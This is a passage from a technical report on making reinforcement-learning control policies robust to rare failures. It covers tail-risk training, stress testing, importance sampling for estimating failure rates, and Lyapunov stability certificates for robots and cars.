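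Earlier predictors estimated how difficult each task was for the policy before its latest update, although the program used these estimates to choose tasks for the updated policy. Wen and colleagues' predictor, ICRPM, uses the most recent tasks and their measured returns to predict how difficult other tasks will be after the update.

The table compares ICRPM with training on the mean over all tasks and with training on CVaR over tasks. Each cell gives the mean return on the worst half of tasks, then on the worst tenth, both averaged over ten runs.

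| Task | Mean over tasks | CVaR over tasks | ICRPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, target speed | −153.6 / −209.9 | −151.1 / −195.5 | −140.5 / −180.2 |
| Walker2D, target speed | 23.5 / −34.2 | 26.1 / −26.0 | 43.2 / −1.5 |
| Reacher, target position | −17.5 / −31.1 | −16.0 / −26.5 | −15.2 / −27.8 |
| Lunar lander | 243.0 / 185.5 | 184.2 / 96.8 | 285.3 / 265.8 |
| ErgoReacher | 83.8 / 70.1 | 85.3 / 72.9 | 86.5 / 78.3 |

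Wen and colleagues also plot the average return over all tasks. ICRPM remained competitive with the other methods on this measure, so its better tail performance didn't require a large sacrifice in average return.

Training on a tail measure doesn't guarantee a better value of that measure. On the lunar lander, training directly on CVaR gave a return of 96.8 on the worst tenth of tasks, compared with 185.5 for training on the mean. The standard errors are 36.6 and 30.4, so the gap may be partly due to chance. The CVaR method had better tail returns on the other four tasks.

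Their theory also assumes that a small change in θ causes at most a proportionate change in a task's difficulty. With the update-sensitive policies described earlier, one update could cut the return by more than half. The constant of proportionality would then have to be very large, which would weaken the error bounds.

None of these scores counts rare failures, because each task contributes only its mean return, as in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*.

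A 2025 experiment on a crane also combined a tail-risk objective with domain randomisation, using eight randomised domains. If a program averages returns within each domain, CVaR at any level up to 12.5% is the mean return in the worst domain. Eight draws can also easily miss a rare type of domain. A 2026 study, described in its paper as extremely preliminary, applies the combination to predictive control, which uses a model to plan actions ahead, for robots that make frequent contact with objects.

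### Training away parameter sensitivity

The methods above respond to variation between episodes or simulators. Rahn and colleagues (2023) instead addressed sensitivity to parameter changes, using the filter described earlier, which rejects TD3 updates that lower the CVaR of post-update returns.

This filter doesn't need the gradient of CVaR, so it can still operate when that gradient vanishes, but it can only select from the updates that ordinary training produces.

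The filter also takes a lot of computation. To have 20 returns in the worst 5%, the program must create and run 400 updated copies of a policy, and it must do this again for each policy it considers. Even with 400 copies, it has a 67% chance of missing a collapse that follows one update in a thousand. The filter is better suited to fragile policies, in which such collapses are common.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tried to avoid this drawback by training PPO with a distributional critic and penalising the skewness or kurtosis of the predicted returns. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much extreme values contribute to its spread.

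The kurtosis penalty reduced the standard deviation of post-update returns on Walker2D from 799 to 196. The distributional critic alone raised it to 1,246, so the penalty was responsible for the improvement. But on HalfCheetah, the penalty raised the standard deviation from 265 to 413, so it doesn't reduce parameter sensitivity in every environment.

Kurtosis is also a strange measure of danger. Policy A has a kurtosis of 998, while a policy that returned 0 in half of its episodes and 1,000 in the rest would have a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. A penalty on kurtosis alone would favour the policy that falls in half of its episodes, so the reward has to prevent this. Kurtosis also doesn't reflect the size of a failure. If policy A lost only one point in its bad episodes instead of 1,000, its kurtosis would be the same.

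The standard deviation that Jabs and colleagues report doesn't measure how often collapses occur either. Suppose a Walker2D policy usually returns 4,000 after an update but drops to 0 after one update in a thousand. Those collapses alone would give a standard deviation of about 126, so a measured value of 196 doesn't rule them out.

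## How can rare failures be found and their frequency bounded?

None of the training methods described so far guarantees a policy without rare failures, so engineers have to test the finished policy separately. A test can try to find an example of a failure, estimate how often failures occur, or prove that none can occur under stated assumptions. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, call these aims falsification, failure probability estimation and verification. Even a long run of successful episodes cannot prove that a policy is safe, because a single fall would disprove it.

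### What plain testing can establish

Plain testing runs the policy under randomly drawn conditions and counts failures. If each episode fails independently with probability p, then n episodes contain no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy that fails in 1 of every 1,000 episodes on average has a 90% chance of showing no failures in 100 episodes and a 37% chance in 1,000. It takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

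The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no failure occurs. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after a hundred episodes without a failure, the upper bound is still about 3%, which is 30 times the rate of policy A from the start of the report. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so one failure in 3,000 episodes is compatible with a rate of one in 630.

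Estimating the failure rate accurately takes far more episodes than finding a first failure. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100,000 episodes of policy A. Tail measures also take many episodes to estimate accurately. CVaR at 1%, computed from 100 episodes, is the return of the worst episode. For policy A, this estimate is 1,000 in 90% of tests and 0 in the others, although the true value is 900.

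The 3/n bound also assumes that the engineer tests one policy once. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes on average gets through 3,000 episodes without a failure about 5% of the time. If an engineer tests 20 such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Retraining and retesting until a policy passes creates the same problem.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* gives an example in which ordinary testing is impractical. A car company decides that one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To show with 95% confidence that the car causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without it causing any.

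### Searching for the worst setting

A directed search looks for the conditions under which a policy does worst. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett et al., 2019) applied this method to agents that navigate computer-generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. The agents matched human performance on average, but when a program optimised the maze layout against them, they failed to find the goal even in surprisingly simple mazes. Mazes that caused one agent to fail also caused others to fail, including agents with quite different network architectures.

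Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) explain in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that the search minimised the agent's expected reward without using gradients. A search of this kind changes the maze, runs the agent, and keeps changes that lower its reward. Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure probability, but the search found some where the agent nearly always failed. The agent kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls, so the difficulty did not come from a complicated layout.

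The maze search had two advantages. An agent's average reward can drop gradually as a maze gets harder, so the program can use it to judge whether a change to the maze helped. The agent also failed almost every time in a bad maze, so a few runs were enough to confirm the result. Neither advantage applies to a robot that falls only occasionally and earns full reward until it falls.

A worst-case search also doesn't show how common the bad settings are. A maze in which the agent always fails could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. A more recent study, *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), comes closer to showing this by looking for features that many hard settings share. It compares a navigation agent's success rate in buildings with and without a feature suspected of exposing a weakness. For one agent, DD-PPO, success was 28.5 points lower when the target was visible from few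 places in its room. For another, Uni-NaVid, it was 37.3 points lower when the agent had to travel a long way before the target came into view. An engineer can measure how often such features occur in real buildings, which isn't possible with a single bad maze. But these weaknesses are much more common than policy A's falls.

### Learning where failures are likely

When failures are too rare to guide a search, weaker versions of the same policy can provide examples of failure. In 2018, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* tested this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid with 21 joints, which failed if it fell while trying to stand. After about 300,000 training episodes, the typical final humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. Training a failure predictor only on that policy's falls would have taken far more episodes than training the policy.

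Policies from earlier in training fall much more often than the finished policy, and the training program has already recorded their episodes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training, and the amount of noise in the actions. To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions, runs the finished policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with a new draw until the policy fails.

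The table gives the median number of episodes to the first failure, over five policies per task.

| Method | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting conditions | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Conditions that caused failures in training | no better than random | 10,000 |
| Highest predicted risk | 5 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was simpler and often helped. But it found no failures for one humanoid policy, which had learned to handle all of those conditions while still failing from others.

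The learned predictor relies on the finished policy failing in ways similar to how its earlier versions failed. That is plausible for a humanoid that has trouble with certain starting poses. It is less plausible if the policy switches to a new gait late in training and that gait makes it fall in a different way. The paper acknowledges that the method is insufficient when the old and new failures are nothing alike.

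For the predictor to help, the risk must also depend on something the tester can choose. If policy A falls because of a random gust halfway through the episode, its risk may be 0.1% from every starting pose, in which case choosing the pose doesn't make falls more frequent. In a chaotic control loop, the risk may depend on such fine details of the starting state that a network can't learn the relationship.

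He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, avoid the first of these problems with a risk model that learns from the current policy's own failures. They trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, on simulated uneven ground. The risk model labels the last few time steps before a failure as dangerous, so one fall supplies several examples. It then scores 10,000 candidate pieces of terrain, and the program tests the robot more often on those with high scores. The program updates the model with the new failures and runs the cycle six times.

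He and colleagues use the failures for retraining as well as for testing. They report that the resulting systems failed 59–67% less often than their baselines in locomotion and manipulation. The risk-guided search may not account for all of this reduction, since the Go2 comparisons used different training budgets and settings.

Retraining on hard cases can also make a policy worse at easy ones. He and colleagues illustrate this with a small classification task, in which they trained two networks on the same number of exceptions and the same number of ordinary cases. The first network's data covered ten kinds of exception but only one kind of ordinary case, and the second's covered the reverse. On the nine kinds of exception missing from the second network's data, the first network was 77.2% accurate and the second 45.4%. On ordinary cases, however, the first was only 70.8% accurate, compared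 with 92.4% for the second. They therefore keep the original policy and use the risk score to decide when to switch to the retrained one. Each round of repairs therefore also requires a new test of ordinary behaviour.

### Searching for a likely sequence of disturbances

*Adaptive stress testing* is useful when failures depend on what happens during an episode. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses the disturbances at each step, such as gusts or sensor errors, while the policy under test stays fixed. Training rewards the program for causing a failure and penalizes it for each unlikely disturbance. If the episode ends without a failure, training usually also penalizes the program based on how far the system was from failing.

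This method penalizes unlikely disturbances, whereas the adversaries used in worst-case training can use any disturbance within a limit without penalty. Suppose that gusts follow a normal distribution and the penalty is the negative logarithm of their probability density. Leaving out a constant, the penalty for a gust of z standard deviations is z²/2. A single gust of 5 standard deviations has a penalty of 12.5, while five successive gusts of 2 standard deviations have a total penalty of 10. If both sequences topple the robot, the program ranks the five moderate gusts higher because they are about 12 times as likely.

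The result is a plausible failure, which is more useful to an engineer than one that requires extreme conditions. But a single example doesn't give a failure rate. Dietrich and colleagues note that searches based on optimisation or reinforcement learning usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. Once a search has found one reliable way to topple the robot, its objective offers little reward for finding another.

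### Turning focused tests into a failure rate

Testing mostly in dangerous conditions makes failures more common than they are in normal use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each test result a weight, which is the probability of the test's conditions in normal use divided by their probability under the *proposal*, the distribution from which the tester draws conditions. CeSoR uses the same kind of weight in training.

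Suppose policy A falls only on slippery floors, which occur in 1% of episodes. It falls in 10% of those episodes, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. The tester runs half of the tests on slippery floors and half on dry ones.

| Floor | Share in normal use | Share of tests | Weight | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0% |
| Slippery | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 10% |

In 1,000 test episodes, the robot falls about 50 times. Each fall counts as 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14% of that rate. Plain testing would need more than 50,000 episodes to be as accurate.

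The tester has to know how common slippery floors are, but not how dangerous they are. If a learned predictor chooses the tests, its errors make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. He and colleagues can therefore use a risk score that ranks conditions without giving accurate probabilities. They record the program's probability of selecting each condition, which is all they need from it to compute the weights.

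When the outcome also depends on chance, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* shows that the best proposal selects each starting condition in proportion to its normal probability times the square root of its failure probability. For example, it oversamples a start that always fails ten times as heavily as one that fails 1% of the time, rather than a hundred times. A few runs are enough for a start that always fails, while the result of a start that is riskier than average but usually safe remains uncertain.

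With this method, the 2018 experiments needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for plain testing. For the car, the method needed 750 episodes and plain testing needed 11,000. Even with a good predictor, estimating the humanoid's failure rate took about 450 times as many episodes as finding one failure, because the estimate has to cover every way of failing.

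The experiments also show that poor estimates of failure rates can lead to choosing a less reliable policy. The researchers tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of plain testing, 36 of the policies had never failed, so the results gave no way to choose among those 36. Using importance sampling, the researchers selected a policy that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by plain testing.

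### When the proposal leaves out a failure

Suppose policy A has a second weakness. Its depth camera gives wrong readings on polished floors, and it falls in 20% of episodes on them. Polished floors make up 0.5% of the floors it encounters, so they add another 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate, bringing the total to 0.2%.

If the proposal never includes a polished floor, the estimate stays near 0.1%, and more tests only narrow the error bars around the wrong number. Including a few polished floors isn't enough either. Suppose they make up one test in 10,000, which gives each a weight of 50. In 98% of runs with 1,000 episodes, the robot never falls on a polished floor and the estimate is again about 0.1%. In the other 2%, one such fall raises the estimate to about 5%. These estimates average the correct 0.2%, but almost every tester would report about half the true rate. Their measured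 error would also be small, because the rare, heavily weighted fall is missing from their data.

For this reason, the good coverage reported in 2018 is hard to reproduce outside a simulator. The researchers could check their estimates because they had also run 20 million plain episodes of the humanoid. They give two reasons to expect reasonable coverage in general. A predictor trained on weaker policies tends to overestimate risk, and their humanoid predictor gives higher risk estimates for unfamiliar starting conditions. They also suggest running plain testing alongside importance sampling, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the plain estimate if plain testing finds several failures.

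A *defensive mixture* limits the weights by drawing a fraction α of the tests from the risky conditions and the rest from normal use, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the maximum is 2, so one fall on a polished floor can no longer raise the estimate to 5%. But the second weakness is no easier to find. In 1,000 tests, only the 500 drawn from normal use can include polished floors, and there is about a 61% chance that none of them produces a fall on a polished floor.

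Dietrich and colleagues use the maximum weight to turn the estimate into a guaranteed upper bound. With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

where Z̄ is the mean weighted number of failures per test, V is its sample variance, and N is the number of tests. (The formal statement in the paper extends the square root over the last term as well, but the proof gives the version above.)

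One test of the method used a car that has to brake behind another. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, learned which starting conditions led to a collision, and the program concentrated its tests on those conditions. The bound exceeded the true collision rate by an amount that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of tests, compared with 1/√N for plain testing.

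However, the advantage depends on the number of tests. At 95% confidence and α = 0.5, the last term is about 17/N, so certifying a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes more than 17,000 tests even if none fails. Plain testing needs only 3,000 episodes without a failure. For a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes, a near-perfect proposal gives a tighter bound than plain testing only after roughly 100,000 tests. Importance sampling can therefore produce a good estimate with far fewer tests than are needed to certify it with this formula.

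When disturbances act throughout an episode, the episode's weight is the product of the weights at every step. A weight of 0.98 at each of 500 steps gives an episode weight of about 0.00004, and slightly different episodes can have very different weights. He et al. warn that both concentrated proposals and such products can produce very large weights.

In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) first search broadly for failure regions, then fit a proposal, a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, to sample those regions efficiently. They constrain the mixture so that the estimate has finite variance, but caution that this doesn't ensure a stable result with limited samples. Their method defines failure as a numerical score crossing a threshold, so someone testing a robot would need a measure such as the torso's lowest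 height, rather than a record of whether the robot fell.

### Counting unstable systems directly

For a linear control loop, a program can determine stability from the eigenvalues, without running any episodes. In discrete time, ρ must be below 1, as in the earlier check. In continuous time, every eigenvalue must have a negative real part.

In the early 1990s, Stengel and Ray developed *stochastic robustness*, which is measured by applying this check to many possible versions of a machine. A program draws the uncertain parameters at random, computes the eigenvalues for each draw, and reports the share of systems that the controller leaves unstable. Fujinami and colleagues class this work with the randomised approaches to robust control, which are meant to give guarantees that hold with high probability rather than in the worst case.

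Doyle's LQG example shows the difference between this measure and the cost. With q = σ = 1, the loop becomes unstable if the motor is 5.6% too strong or about 8% too weak. Suppose the strength of real motors varies around the expected value with a standard deviation of 2%. Then about 0.27% of machines, or one in 370, are unstable. A program that samples 10,000 motors would find about 27 unstable machines.

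A short simulation could easily miss the instability in these machines, because with a motor 6% too strong, an error takes around 400 time units to grow a hundredfold. The eigenvalues show the instability regardless of episode length, discount factor or reward scale.

Even if none of 3,000 sampled machines is unstable, the 95% upper bound on the share of unstable machines is again 0.1%. A barely stable machine also counts as a success, so the share should accompany a measure of performance.

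The measure is harder to use with a neural-network policy because the closed loop is no longer linear. An engineer can linearize the loop around a balanced pose, or around a repeating gait by tracking how a small error changes from one stride to the next. The eigenvalues then describe only the response to small disturbances, so a robot that recovers from every small push can still fall after a large one.

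### Proving that no failure can occur

A *Lyapunov certificate* can cover large disturbances as well. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step than before it:

V(next state) < V(current state)

If this holds at every state where V is at most some number c, except the target itself, then every run that starts in that region stays there and, under mild conditions, converges to the target. A Lyapunov exponent, by contrast, is an average over simulated runs, so it can't be used to prove anything about other runs.

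In the toy system described earlier, where each step multiplies the position by θ, V = x² is a certificate for θ = 0.999 because V shrinks by 0.2% per step. For θ = 1.001, V grows and the condition fails at every position except 0. The two systems had nearly the same discounted cost.

A certificate for a noisy system has to assume a limit on the disturbances. Take x′ = 0.9x + w, where the system fails if |x| exceeds 1. If |w| never exceeds 0.1, a run that starts with |x| at most 1 will stay in that range, but if w follows a normal distribution, however small its spread, a large enough disturbance will eventually push the state out. A certificate for a walking robot could therefore rule out falls in winds up to a stated strength, but not in the one gust in a thousand that is stronger.

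For a neural-network policy, the inequality is hard to check at every state in a region, since testing sampled states leaves gaps between them. One approach is to train a second network to serve as V and then check the inequality with a verification program. Kohli and colleagues describe a basic tool for such checks, *interval bound propagation*. The program starts with a box of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a box that must contain all the network's outputs. If the inequality holds for the least favourable values in the output box, it holds for every state in the input box.

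These bounds are often too loose. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always 0. The check can therefore fail even though the inequality is true, and the program then splits the input box into smaller ones and tries again. Splitting each state variable into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables, a trillion for twelve, and 10⁴² for the positions and velocities of 21 joints. Verification programs split only the boxes where the check fails, but the number of boxes can still grow very quickly with the number of variables.

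In 2019, Kohli and colleagues wrote that formal verification did not easily scale to modern deep learning systems. In 2026, Dietrich and colleagues still described verification methods as having limited scalability for real-world systems.

On complex robots, a Lyapunov function can instead be part of the reward. In *Chasing Stability*, Olkin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to run by following precomputed motions. Their Lyapunov function, V, measures how far the robot's joints and limbs are from their planned positions and speeds. The reward is higher when V is small and includes a penalty whenever V falls more slowly than a chosen rate. The real robot ran on a treadmill and outdoors, and withstood pushes to its torso and feet.

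This isn't a certificate, because training maximises the average reward and a policy can violate the condition in some states without losing much reward. The penalty for violating it has a weight of 1, compared with 10 for keeping V small. The function V also comes from a simplified model in which each joint or limb moves independently, not from the dynamics of the whole robot. Olkin and colleagues point out that older running controllers for two-legged robots could be certified as stable if they corrected errors quickly enough to offset the shock of each footfall. Those proofs generally concern a steady, repeating gait, and depend on how far the robot can deviate from it and still recover.

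Even a complete proof applies only to the model it uses. In their braking example, Dietrich and colleagues calculate safe starting conditions by assuming that a car can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. They then test those conditions with a car that can slow down by only 3 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second, the stopping distance rises from 25 to 67 metres, so some starts that were safe in the original model end in a collision. Their method estimates how often that happens by sampling from a more accurate simulator, and it doesn't require proving anything about that simulator.
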